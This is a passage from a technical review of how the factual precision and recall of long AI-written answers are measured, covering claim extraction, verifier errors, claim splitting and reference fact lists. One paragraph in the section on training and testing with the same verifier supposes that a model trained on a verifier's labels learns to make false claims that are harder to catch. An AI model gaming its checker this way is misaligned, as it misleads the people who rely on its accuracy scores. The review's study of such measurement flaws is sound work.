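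The .788 may overstate how well the highlights locate an error. It pools steps from all the solutions, so it may partly reflect which problems are hard. This is more likely because Wu and colleagues report that confidences within a solution are strongly correlated. An AUROC calculated within each solution, like the one Amit and colleagues use for long answers, would show how often a faulty step gets lower confidence than a correct step in the same solution.

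Some reinforcement learning methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward as the model writes. For whole answers, the critic's prediction had the lowest calibration error of any score tested on BeyondAIME (.061), but it was of little use for individual steps. It fell when the solution ran into a contradiction, not at the earlier mistake that caused it, so a system based on it would highlight the wrong line.

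Highlighting would also suit factual answers in which deletion misleads. In the Ice Bucket Challenge example, readers would still have seen the correct figure of $115 million, marked as doubtful. However, highlighting leaves false statements in the text. Measured error rates fall only because highlighted statements no longer count as assertions. The benefit therefore depends on readers paying attention to the marks, but Wu and colleagues tested their system with an AI judge, not with readers. Liu and Wang's CURE both deletes claims below τ and prints a confidence next to each one that remains.

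### What carries over to long factual answers

Some of the ability to rank answers transfers from mathematics to facts. Wu and colleagues tested their model, trained only on mathematics, on the original SimpleQA, and the AUROC rose from .561 to .704. But the model's confidences were far too high. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of .459, so the paper's comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro, at .451, is weak evidence of good calibration. With a threshold of .5, the published figures imply that at most about 11% of the answers shown were correct. A developer would still need labelled factual answers to choose a usable threshold.

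The training method for steps is harder to apply to biographies. Unlike a mathematics problem, a biography has no final answer that shows whether something went wrong along the way. The closest equivalent is whether every claim in the biography is correct, which is a very strict test. Developers could instead label the claims with a verifier, as Liu and Wang do, and train on each claim's label.

RLEC has a similar limitation, because it decides whether to give a short answer as a whole. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their rule could cover long answers by counting any response with a falsehood as an error, though they add that it would be natural to consider the number of errors. Counting any falsehood as an error would set the same strict standard as a conformal guarantee of no false claims.

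A target for each claim would be more useful. A developer could use the CURE reward, the sum of z − ε over all claims, but vary ε during training and state it in the prompt. Users could then choose ε themselves, and the historian who wants claims with even odds of being true could ask for them. None of the studies described here trained a model this way.

In theory, the problems He and colleagues found would be less serious here. The penalty per claim never exceeds 1, so high targets couldn't outweigh the others. Dividing by the standard deviation would also be less harmful, because long answers vary in both length and number of correct claims. In the ten-claim example, the full answer scores higher than the three-claim version at ε = 0.2 and lower at ε = 0.6. Division can change the size of that difference but not which answer scores higher, so the model would still learn that the target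 matters. The harder problem is that one score has to guide decisions about dozens of claims, which probably also hurt joint training in CURE.

A model trained this way would also have to write a new answer for each target, and the stricter answer might include claims missing from the looser one. A filter avoids this because it only deletes claims. Moon found the same advantage for a threshold applied outside the model, since raising t can never make the model answer more questions. But an outside threshold can fail on new material. One that Moon calibrated on TriviaQA scored worse on PopQA at t = .75 than simply giving the model the option to abstain.

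## Measuring precision: what counts as a claim and as support

Measured precision is the share of an answer's claims that a verifier accepts, so it depends on the verifier as well as the answer. Changing how a program splits the text into claims, or where it looks for evidence, can move precision by tens of points for the same answer. AUROC, calibration error and training rewards also depend on the verifier's labels.

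### From a sentence to a label

Suppose a model writes about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that "she was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use this example to show how a claim can go wrong on the way to its label. A scoring program usually takes four steps:

1. It extracts claims, either keeping the sentence whole or splitting it into the medal, the event and the year.
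2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. It searches for evidence.
4. A language model compares the claim with the evidence and chooses a label.

If the program adds only the name, the search may find a different Ann Jansson who did win a medal, and the verifier will accept a false claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" avoids this confusion. Also adding her birth date and club could make the verifier reject true claims about her, because few pages mention all those details.

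FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) uses a model to split each sentence into all the claims it makes, then checks each claim against Wikipedia. *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which added a rewriting step, a relevance check and repeated web searches. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both methods extract opinions, which can't be verified, and that SAFE also produces trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number". Their extractor reads the neighbouring sentences and looks only for verifiable claims. Annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

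Claimify, presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), extracts claims but doesn't verify them. It discards sentences that remain ambiguous in context, which were at most 5.4% of those tested. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) processes longer passages at once. For evidence, it uses whole web pages averaging about 7,000 words instead of search snippets of about 24 words.

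| Method | Claims extracted | Context added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Everything stated | None | Wikipedia passages |
| SAFE | Everything stated, minus irrelevant claims | In a separate step | Several web searches per claim |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims | During extraction | Snippets from up to ten search results |
| Claimify | Verifiable claims from unambiguous sentences | During extraction, with inferred words in brackets | None |
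| FaStfact | Verifiable claims | During extraction | The extracting model's own knowledge if it is confident, otherwise web pages |

FaStfact saves money by skipping the search when the model that extracts the claims is confident of the label. This is risky in a test of confidence scores, because if the extracting model and the tested model share a misconception, the test will count a confident error as correct.

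### Agreement with human labels

Min and colleagues had two people label a tenth of their data, and the two agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Seven automatic verifiers varied far more, putting the precision of ChatGPT's biographies between 50.5% and 90.1%, compared with 58.3% from human labels. The highest figure came from asking ChatGPT whether each fact was true without showing it any evidence.

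The verifier that came closest, at 58.7%, classified individual facts less accurately than ChatGPT with retrieved passages. ChatGPT's errors were mostly in accepting unsupported facts, so it overestimated precision at 65.1%. The other verifier wrongly accepted some facts and wrongly rejected others, and these errors largely cancelled out. Such a verifier may be good enough for comparing the average precision of two models, but it is less suitable for testing a filter, because a filter has to find the particular claims that are false.

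SAFE agreed with 72.0% of the human labels on 16,011 facts from the same biographies. Wei and colleagues re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged that SAFE was right four times as often as the annotators were. Part of the difference may be because the annotators used only Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web.

For VeriScore, three people labelled 50 claims using the same search results. All three agreed on 82%, and two agreed on another 14%. This shows that people read the evidence similarly, but not that the evidence was good enough.

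Wan and colleagues report that annotators agreed with 92.9% of FaStfact's labels overall and 87.5% on biographies. On a score that combines precision with the number of claims, human labels gave an average of .792, compared with .780 for FaStfact, .899 for VeriScore and .960 for SAFE. But the annotators worked by revising FaStfact's output, which favours FaStfact. FaStfact's average is also close to the human one partly because its errors cancel out: it scored biographies too high (.677, against .522 from human labels) and the other four sets of questions too low.

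Extraction can also miss claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tested extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o as the judge. About 99% of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore followed from the original text, but VeriScore's claims covered only 56.1% of the verifiable information, while Claimify's covered 87.6%. Wan and colleagues estimate that VeriScore misses less than this, with the number of missed claims equal to 10% to 19% of the number it extracts. By either estimate, VeriScore measures precision without checking some of the claims in an answer.

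### One model with scores of 46% and 8%

Liu and Wang measured a precision of 45.7% for Llama 3.1 8B's biographies. In April 2026, Jafari and colleagues reported 8.0% for the same model. Both groups extracted claims with VeriScore's method and counted every unsupported claim as an error, but they used different evidence. VeriScore searches the web separately for each claim. Jafari and colleagues retrieved a set of Wikipedia passages for each person and judged the whole biography against that set.

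The set was probably too small. The passages yielded an average of 11.4 distinct facts per person, while Llama made about 3.2 times as many claims. If each fact supported only one claim, precision could not exceed about 31%, even if the biography was entirely accurate. This limit is rough because one fact can support several claims and the list of facts may be incomplete.

Gaps in Wikipedia probably explain little of the low score. In 2023, human annotators found support in Wikipedia for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims about the same 183 people, while Jafari and colleagues measured 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a newer model. More likely, their search missed relevant passages or their AI judge was too strict. They did not compare the judge's labels with human ones, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

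The 45.7% isn't necessarily right either, since Chen and colleagues got 25.9% for the same model with VeriScore.

The choice of evidence also changes what a confidence score means. A score calibrated to Jafari and colleagues' labels would estimate the chance that the retrieved passages support a claim. Even claims that are almost certainly true could get low scores, and a threshold of .8 would delete most of them.

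### "Not supported" is not the same as "false"

Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted 9 (3%) and left 135 (42%) undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as "unsupported", which gives a precision of 55%. If all the undecided claims were true, precision would be 97%. Precision was 95% among the claims that the search results could settle.

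Min and colleagues found a similar pattern when they examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as not supported. Individual sentences in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, five were subjective, and three were labelling mistakes. One was irrelevant, and on the last, Wikipedia contradicted itself.

Better evidence can settle more of the doubtful claims. Wan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the smartphone market grew 27% a year from 2010 to 2015. Search snippets did not settle it, but a full web page had sales figures for each year. These work out to growth of about 37% a year, so FaStfact could mark the claim as false. Measured precision would not change, because unsettled and false claims both count as errors. Full pages raise measured precision only when they confirm claims that snippets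 could not.

A reader may also want the filter to treat unconfirmed claims differently from contradicted ones. A company writing medical leaflets might delete both, while a historian might keep the unconfirmed claims as leads. The historian would need more than a binary label, which groups the two kinds together.

### How splitting changes the score

The ten-claim example from the first section has six correct claims, for a precision of .60. If an extractor splits one of the correct claims into four overlapping ones, the answer has nine correct claims out of 13, and its precision rises to .69. Splitting a false claim into three trivial truths and one falsehood instead has the same effect.

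Song and colleagues found this kind of splitting in SAFE. From one statement about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) describes a dataset of real-world claims that people split into parts and labelled. Splitting lowered the share that was false from 20.3% to 8.3% and raised the share that was true from 48.4% to 57.7%. This would happen if many false claims contained just one false part.

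Different splitting methods also find very different numbers of claims in the same text. Gunjal and Durrett cite averages from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, taken from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024). *A Closer Look* found that FActScore's results depend on the splitting method. The method that scored best on its measure of splitting quality gave lower precision than most of the others, so a developer could get a better precision score by choosing a worse method. With one method, the original sentence supported only 86% of the extracted claims, so a model could be marked down for claims it never made.

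Splitting claims more finely doesn't reliably help the verifier. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested splitting by passing a claim only if all of its parts passed. This made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy as a verifier, had mixed effects on specialised verifiers, and raised the cost two to four times. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites evidence that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones, and *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that the best claim size depends on the verifier. *The Alignment Bottleneck* found that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and reliable labels, but could do harm otherwise.

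*Core* (2024) proposes preventing padding by counting only claims that are informative and distinct. Of the four statements about Longwood House, only the fullest would remain, and the precision of both padded ten-claim answers would return to .60. Deleting exact duplicates is easier but does much less to prevent padding. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed duplicates from 73,681 extracted claims, they lost only 0.6% of them. *TriQua* (2026) instead keeps details such as dates attached to the basic fact, so the year someone won a medal doesn't become a separate claim.

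### Lost and added context

A claim can be clear to a reader and still mislead a verifier if it omits context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric cars on which John Smith supports government regulations. An extractor might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations". If a search then found that he opposes regulations on healthcare, the verifier would reject the claim.

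To measure the problem, they added as much context as possible to each extracted claim and repeated the search. When they searched with Google, the added context reversed the label for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on the extractor. Some claims lost support and others gained it, so the effect on average precision would be smaller.

Hand checks can miss claims whose labels would change with more context. Bouchard and colleagues read 410 of the claims in their study and found only one that misrepresented the answer and 13 (3.2%) that needed more context. They checked whether a person could understand each claim, not whether its label would change.

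Adding context to a supported claim can make it unsupported. Gunjal and Durrett wrote artificial evidence that supported the original claim but left out a detail that the rewriting had added. SAFE's rewriting prompt turned 3.9% of all claims from supported to unsupported, and a simpler prompt did so for 13.4%. The researchers inspected these cases and judged that the rewriting had added too much in 44% of them for SAFE's prompt (about 2% of all claims) and 73% for the simpler prompt (about 10%). The rates in ordinary use could be quite different, because the researchers designed the evidence to expose the problem.

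### How verifier errors distort the results

Let a be the share of correct claims that a verifier accepts and b the share of false claims that it accepts. If the true precision is π, then

$$\text{measured precision} = a\pi + b(1-\pi) .$$

Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct claims and accepts 20% of false ones, so a = .90 and b = .20.

| True precision | .60 | .80 | .95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
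| Measured precision | .62 | .76 | .865 | .90 |

If a strict threshold raises true precision from .60 to .95, measured precision rises by only 24.5 points instead of 35. A perfect answer would score only .90 on average. A developer who weighs the measured gain against the lost recall may reject a threshold that is worth using.

The verifier's errors matter more as answers improve. At a true precision of .95, the verifier rejects 13.5 claims in every 100, and 9.5 of those (70%) are correct. A good confidence score will seem to fail because it rates these correct claims highly.

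The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate if the verifier's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence scores. Let A be the true AUROC, u the share of accepted claims that are really correct, and v the share of rejected claims that are really correct. Then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac12 + (u-v)\left(A-\tfrac12\right) .$$

At a true precision of .80, u is .95 and v is .33, so a score with a true AUROC of .80 would have a measured AUROC of about .68. At a true precision of .95, its measured AUROC would be .59. CURE's AUROC of about .67 may therefore understate how well its scores rank claims. The figure could also be too high if the model and the verifier tend to make the same mistakes.

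This verifier would also distort measurements of calibration. Perfectly calibrated claims at .95 confidence would appear correct 86.5% of the time, and those at .30 would appear correct 41% of the time. The model would look overconfident about its high-confidence claims and underconfident about its low-confidence ones.

A conformal filter that aims for answers with no false claims is especially sensitive to verifier errors. If a verifier wrongly rejects about 10% of correct claims and its errors are independent, it will accept all 25 correct claims in an answer only about 7% of the time. Calibrating the filter on the verifier's labels would set the confidence threshold τ far too high.

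The same errors change the effect of the training penalty ε. A claim with probability q of being correct has probability aq + b(1 − q) of earning the reward, so an ideal model includes it only if

$$q > \frac{\varepsilon-b}{a-b} .$$

With this verifier, a penalty of .6 produces a cut-off of .57, close to the intended one. But a penalty of .2 lets in every claim, and a penalty of .9 rules out even claims that are certain.

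Developers can estimate the true precision by reversing the first formula:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{measured precision}-b}{a-b} .$$

This requires good estimates of a and b. If the measured precision is .865 and b is .20, the formula gives .95 when a is .90 but only .89 when a is .95. The error rates may also differ between subjects and between models, so developers can't safely reuse estimates from another study.

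### What a label audit changed

In their September 2026 study of short trivia answers, Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that a program had marked wrong after comparing it with a list of accepted answers. The program had rejected "Hazell" because the list had "James Hazell". The list also wrongly credited Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, so the program rejected the model's correct answer of eight.

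The researchers corrected four of DeepSeek Flash's labels and three of Claude Sonnet 5's, and dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude. The researchers attribute four points of DeepSeek's gain and three of Claude's to the corrected labels. These changes removed about a third of each model's recorded errors.

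The models also looked much better calibrated, because a confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. If a model has .99 confidence in four correct answers out of 99 and the program marks all four wrong, its Brier score gets worse by about .04. DeepSeek's score after the audit was .042, so four such labeling errors would nearly double it.

However, the audit could only raise accuracy, because nobody rechecked the answers that the program had accepted. The results also come from just 99 short answers per model. In the same study's audit of biographies, the researchers overturned 15 of 20 "contradicted" labels, which suggests that long answers can have worse labelling problems.

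### Training and testing with the same verifier

Liu and Wang used VeriScore both to correct the confidences in CURE's first training examples and to measure its final precision. They don't name the verifier that produced the correctness labels for the later stages. A model trained on one verifier's labels may learn what that verifier accepts as well as what is true.

Suppose a model's true precision is .80 before and after training, but it learns to make false claims that are harder to catch. If the verifier then accepts 50% of false claims instead of 20%, measured precision rises from .76 to .82. A model could also learn to favour facts that appear in search snippets. The verifier would then accept a larger share of its correct claims, and readers might find the answer easier to check, but the answer would not be more accurate.

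Testing with a different verifier model, as Chen and colleagues did, helps less if both verifiers rely on the same search results or share the same misconceptions. A test of CURE that avoided these problems would need several changes:

- One extractor should process every system's final answers, including CURE's.
- Annotators should search for evidence themselves, without seeing which system made a claim or how confident it was.
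- They should check claims that the automatic verifier accepted as well as those it rejected, which gives estimates of both a and b for each system.
- They should label contradicted and undecided claims separately.
- Two people should label each claim and a third should settle disagreements, since human labels also contain errors.

To estimate a precision of about .85 to within three points, annotators would need to label around 550 independent claims. Claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so in practice they would need more. The cost is still manageable. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography in 2023, and at that price two annotators could label 200 biographies from each of two systems for about $3,200.

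## Measuring recall: what a complete answer should contain

Annotators can measure precision by checking the claims in an answer against evidence. To measure recall, they also need a list of the facts the answer should have contained, and no such list exists for an open question. What belongs in a biography of Marie Curie, for example, depends on whether the reader is a schoolchild or a historian of chemistry. Li and colleagues call it infeasible to define the full set of expected facts for open-domain writing. Published recall figures therefore rely on substitutes for this list, and the choice of substitute can determine which threshold looks best.

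### A target number of facts

The simplest substitute does without a list. Wei and colleagues, who introduced SAFE in 2024, chose a number K of correct claims that a complete answer should make. For an answer with N claims, of which the verifier supports S,

$$P=\frac{S}{N},\qquad R_K=\min\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

and the score is 0 if S is 0. The table applies this to the ten-claim example.

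| Version | Precision | F1@K, K = 12 | F1@K, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | .60 | .55 | .75 |
| Five claims (τ = .80) | .80 | .47 | .89 |
| Three claims (τ = .92) | 1.00 | .40 | .86 |

With K at 12, filtering only lowers the score. With K at 4, the version filtered at .80 scores highest. Raising K from 5 to 6 is enough to put the full answer ahead of the five-claim version.

While an answer has fewer than K correct claims, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(N + K). Adding a claim with probability q of being correct then raises the expected score if

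$$q > \frac{S}{N+K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2} .$$

The score can't exceed 1, so this bar can't exceed .5. For the full answer with K at 12, it is about .27, low enough to admit even the claim with a confidence of .30. Once the answer has K correct claims, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the average claim in the answer. Tuning a filter to F1@K therefore means accepting some claims that are probably wrong until the answer reaches K correct claims, then being much stricter, which few users want.

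Researchers also choose K in different ways. An answer with 32 correct claims out of 40 would score .89 with a K of 32 and .62 with a K of 64. Song and colleagues used the median number of claims that 16 models made on each kind of question, which gave 32 for LongFact and 11 for ShareGPT, a set of ordinary chatbot requests. Adding wordier models to the comparison would raise K and lower the other models' recall. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes the median of supported claims only, which gives a smaller K. Chen and colleagues, who trained Llama with the three-part reward, rejected K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reported the number of supported claims instead.

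Using a single K for a whole set of questions also penalises short answers. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The earlier one wrote about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0 on average, while the later one wrote about nine and scored 43.5. They attribute the gap to length. Claims also count towards K even if they aren't about the question, so the model that replied to "Who is Leon Wildes?" with facts about immigration law could have reached perfect recall.

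### A list of facts for each question

If each question has a list of the facts a complete answer should contain, evaluators can see which facts an answer missed as well as how many. The idea comes from tests of search systems. In 2003, assessors at TREC, an evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, read relevant documents and listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes a version in which a language model does this work.

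FactRBench, which was used to measure CURE's recall, has 1,096 questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*VeriFact*, 2025), a team that included both of CURE's developers, gathered its facts in two ways. For 649 questions that people had put to chatbots, they had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B write answers. They extracted the claims, checked them with Google searches, and kept the supported ones, about 71 per answer. For the other 447 questions, which came from Reddit forums such as r/AskHistorians, they took the facts from popular human answers, about three per question. The team removed questions with too many acceptable answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo.

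To score a new answer, Llama 3.3 70B decides for each reference fact whether the answer supports it. One question was why English is not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that the country has no official language at the federal level. Everything in the reply was correct, but it gave no reasons, so precision was 100% and recall 34%. (An executive order made English the official language in March 2025, so reference lists can also go out of date.)

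The table shows four of the 12 models tested. An asterisk marks models that helped to write the list.

| Model | Precision, model-written lists | Recall, model-written lists | Precision, Reddit lists | Recall, Reddit lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 77.1%* | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 68.4%* | 73.2% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 67.3% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 12.7% |

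On the Reddit questions, precision is 4 to 13 points lower, but recall is only a fifth to a quarter as high. Liu and colleagues suggest that human answers are far more diverse than model answers. A model that gives typical model answers will cover much of a list that other models wrote.

They also warn that the scores marked with an asterisk may be inflated, and the rankings support this. The four contributing models take the top four places for recall on the lists they helped to write. On the Reddit lists, Llama 3.1 405B drops from fourth place to ninth. The Reddit lists also cover different questions, so the change in ranking doesn't prove that the scores are inflated.

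Repeated facts may distort the lists further. Liu and colleagues describe pooling the four models' facts but don't mention merging repeats. If the repeats remain, a fact that all four models state counts four times. *MAD-Fact* (2025) merges repeats, but it deliberately gives more weight to facts that more models mention, and it treats the merged list as exhaustive. With either method, leaving out a fact that none of the contributing models mentions doesn't lower an answer's recall.

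### True claims that are not on the list

A true claim outside the list counts towards precision but not recall, so deleting it does not lower recall. Suppose the list for the ten-claim answer omits two of the answer's correct claims, claims 6 and 8. Recall before filtering is then 4/12. A threshold of .80 deletes both claims along with three false ones, which raises precision from .60 to .80 and leaves recall at 4/12, even though the reader has lost two true statements.

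Lists written by models probably make this more common. A model is likely to repeat the facts that several models state across its own samples too, so an agreement score would rank those facts highly. The filter would then mostly delete claims that are not on the list, and the measured loss of recall would be smaller than the real loss.

Liu and colleagues write that gaps in the list lead to underestimated recall, but this happens only if the answer covers a larger share of the missing facts than of the listed ones. Suppose a question calls for 24 facts, the list has 12, and the answer covers six of those, for a measured recall of .50. If the answer also covers nine of the 12 missing facts, its true recall is 15/24, or .63, so the measured figure is too low. If it covers only one of them, its true recall is 7/24, or .29, and the measured figure is too high. Overestimation seems more likely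 when models write the list, because a fifth model will often omit facts that four others left out.

### Matching facts at different levels of detail

Even with a good list, someone has to decide whether an answer covers each fact. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) gives the example of a question about European film directors. A program that compares words will miss Federico Fellini if the answer calls him "Il Maestro", and may give credit for Ingmar Bergman when the answer mentions only his son. A language model that reads the reference and the answer together handles nicknames better, but it sometimes matches a passage in the reference with itself instead of with the answer.

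Ardestani and colleagues also insist that the list and the answer be split to the same level of detail, which matters a lot for filters. Suppose the list contains "Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*", and the answer covers it with two claims, one giving the director and the other the year. If a filter deletes the year, the whole fact counts as missing. A list that split the fact in two would still give credit for the director. If the same thing happened to every fact, filtering would cut recall from 1 to 0 on the coarse list and from 1 to 0.5 on the fine one.

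*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) shows that recall scores can depend heavily on the method of matching. Five models answered 500 Reddit questions using three web texts per question, which also served as the reference. One method turned the texts into detailed questions and compared the replies, while a more direct method asked a language model to list the covered and missing facts. The most complete model, gpt-oss-120b, scored .71 with detailed questions and .83 with the direct method. The least complete, Qwen2.5 72B, scored .66 and .73. Changing the method therefore moved gpt-oss-120b's score by .12, more than the gap between the two models under either method. Dejl and colleagues think the detailed questions covered more facts. But when they checked 50 examples from another dataset, they judged the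 output fully correct for 66% with detailed questions and 88% with the direct method.

Matching errors can also make filters appear to lose less recall than they do. If a matcher recognises 90% of covered facts but wrongly credits 20% of missing ones, a fall in true recall from .50 to .33 is measured as a fall from .55 to .43.

### Giving important facts more weight

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* that some omissions matter more than others. For example, an answer to "How many planets are in the solar system?" can name all the planets without giving the number. They had GPT-4o write answers to 6,733 queries and then remove the most important piece of information from each one. A language model had labelled some of the reference facts as vital.

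| Measure | Definite questions: original | Definite questions: key fact removed | Open requests: original | Open requests: key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 82.6% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Recall, all facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 24.4% | 18.6% |
| Recall, vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 40.9% | 29.9% |

Precision did not reflect the loss. On questions with a definite answer, recall of vital facts nearly halved, falling much more than recall of all facts. On open requests such as biographies, recall of vital facts and recall of all facts fell by similar proportions. The edits removed roughly a quarter to a third of all claims, so some of the fall in recall comes from losing more than the key fact. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that importance is unclear for open requests, since nobody has established whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. Their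 model labelled about 40% of the facts for such requests as vital.

Jafari and colleagues use a finer scale. They retrieve documents for each question, extract facts, and merge near-duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, r, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, s, meaning how central it is to the topic. The weight of a fact and the weighted recall are

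$$w=\alpha\,\frac{r-1}{4}+\beta\,\frac{s-1}{4},\qquad \text{weighted recall}=\frac{\sum_{\text{covered}} w}{\sum_{\text{all}} w} .$$

With α and β both 1, a fact rated 5 on both scales has a weight of 2, and one rated 2 on both has a weight of .5. Suppose three of the 12 reference facts in the ten-claim example have a weight of 2 and the other nine have .5, and the answer covers all three important facts and three minor ones. Its weighted recall is 7.5/10.5, or .71, while its plain recall is .50. Filtering at .80 removes two correct claims, which lowers plain recall to .33 whichever facts they cover, but lowers weighted recall to .62 if both are minor and .33 if both are important.

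Jafari and colleagues tested six models on biographies, LongFact, and LongForm, whose requests were written by a language model to fit existing documents. The recall figures below weight all facts equally.

| Model | Recall, biographies | Recall, LongForm | Recall, LongFact | Precision, LongFact | Claims per reference fact, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 5.3% | 30.3% | 35.9% | 4.1 |
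| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.9% | 8.5% | 31.8% | 34.4% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% | 35.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.1% | 7.2% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9% | 8.3% | 44.4% | 28.6% | 8.1 |

The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact half the models had higher recall than precision.

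The recall figures for biographies are suspiciously low. Llama 3.1 8B made about 36 claims per person but covered an average of barely 0.5 facts out of 11. The prompts may be partly responsible. The extraction prompt asks for new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and tells the model to avoid general statements. One of its sample facts combines an award nomination with the award's category, the actor's role, the series and the year. The matching prompt requires the answer to state or clearly imply the whole fact, so an answer that mentioned the nomination but not the category might get no credit. The figures are therefore weak evidence that models leave out 90% or more of what a reader needs.

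The finding about important facts is more convincing. Jafari and colleagues report that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list. The unedited answers in the study by Wanner and colleagues show the same pattern, covering 41% of vital facts and 24% of all facts on open requests. Neither study tested a filter, but if models are also more confident about important facts, a filter would delete minor ones first, and weighted recall would fall more slowly than plain recall.

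### Whether longer answers cost precision

Writing more doesn't reliably trade precision for recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made over 50% more claims than GPT-4o-mini, but its recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower. Among the other five models, longer answers did not go with lower precision. In biographies, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B made about the same number of claims, but GPT-4o-mini had nearly twice the recall and higher precision.

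These comparisons are between different models, so they mix the effect of length with differences in knowledge. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) varied the length requested in the prompt and found that the precision of biographies fell slightly, from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were correct. A reader would prefer the short version only if they considered an error more than eight times as bad as an omission.

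### Recall compared with retention

If every correct claim covers exactly one reference fact, as in the original ten-claim example, the two measures are linked by

$$\text{recall}(\tau)=\text{recall}(0)\times\text{retention}(\tau) .$$

At a threshold of .80 this gives 6/12 × 4/6 = 4/12. The number of points by which a filter lowers recall therefore depends on recall before filtering. Suppose a filter deleted half of GPT-4o's correct claims on FactRBench. Retention would be 50% on both sets of lists, but by this formula recall would fall by 39 points on the model-written lists and by only 8 on the Reddit lists. A developer could make the loss look small by reporting results on the harder Reddit lists.

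A filter can keep most of an answer's correct claims and still sharply reduce recall. Suppose an answer makes 20 correct claims, of which 17 are background and three cover three of the six facts a complete answer should contain. If the filter deletes two of those three and no other correct claims, retention is 90%, but recall drops from 3/6 to 1/6. Filtering by agreement scores could cause this, since the scores are higher for general remarks that recur from sample to sample. Deleting one of two claims that repeat the same fact lowers retention but not recall.

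Some papers report the share of all claims that survive, which is different again because it includes false ones. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) gives figures of 11% to 43% for conformal filters with a 95% target. Readers can convert such a figure if they know the precision before and after filtering, pooled over the same claims:

$$\text{retention}=\text{share of claims kept}\times\frac{\text{precision after}}{\text{precision before}} .$$

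In the ten-claim example at .80, this is .50 × .80/.60, or .67.

### What makes two curves comparable

Rehman and Yeh recommend reporting factuality after filtering together with retention and abstention. Those measures are enough to compare two filters on the same answers. Comparing the frontiers of two systems also requires measuring precision and recall on the same questions, which was not done for CURE's frontier. Both should be measured on the same filtered text, after any rewriting.

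Researchers should publish the reference list, with its source and the number of facts per question. If a tested model helped to write the list, they should recalculate its recall without the facts that only that model supplied. They should use one matcher for every system and check by hand a sample of the facts it marked as covered and of those it marked as missing. Reporting both weighted and plain recall would show whether a filter mainly removes minor facts.

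Each curve should also include the unfiltered answer and show retention at every threshold after that. Papers should state how they score empty answers. If a strict threshold removes every claim from half of the answers and the rest have an average recall of .40, recall is .40 with the empty answers left out and .20 with them counted as zero. Readers can convert one figure to the other if they know the non-empty rate. Papers that use F1@K can avoid most disputes over K by publishing N and S for every answer, so that anyone can recompute the scores with a different target.
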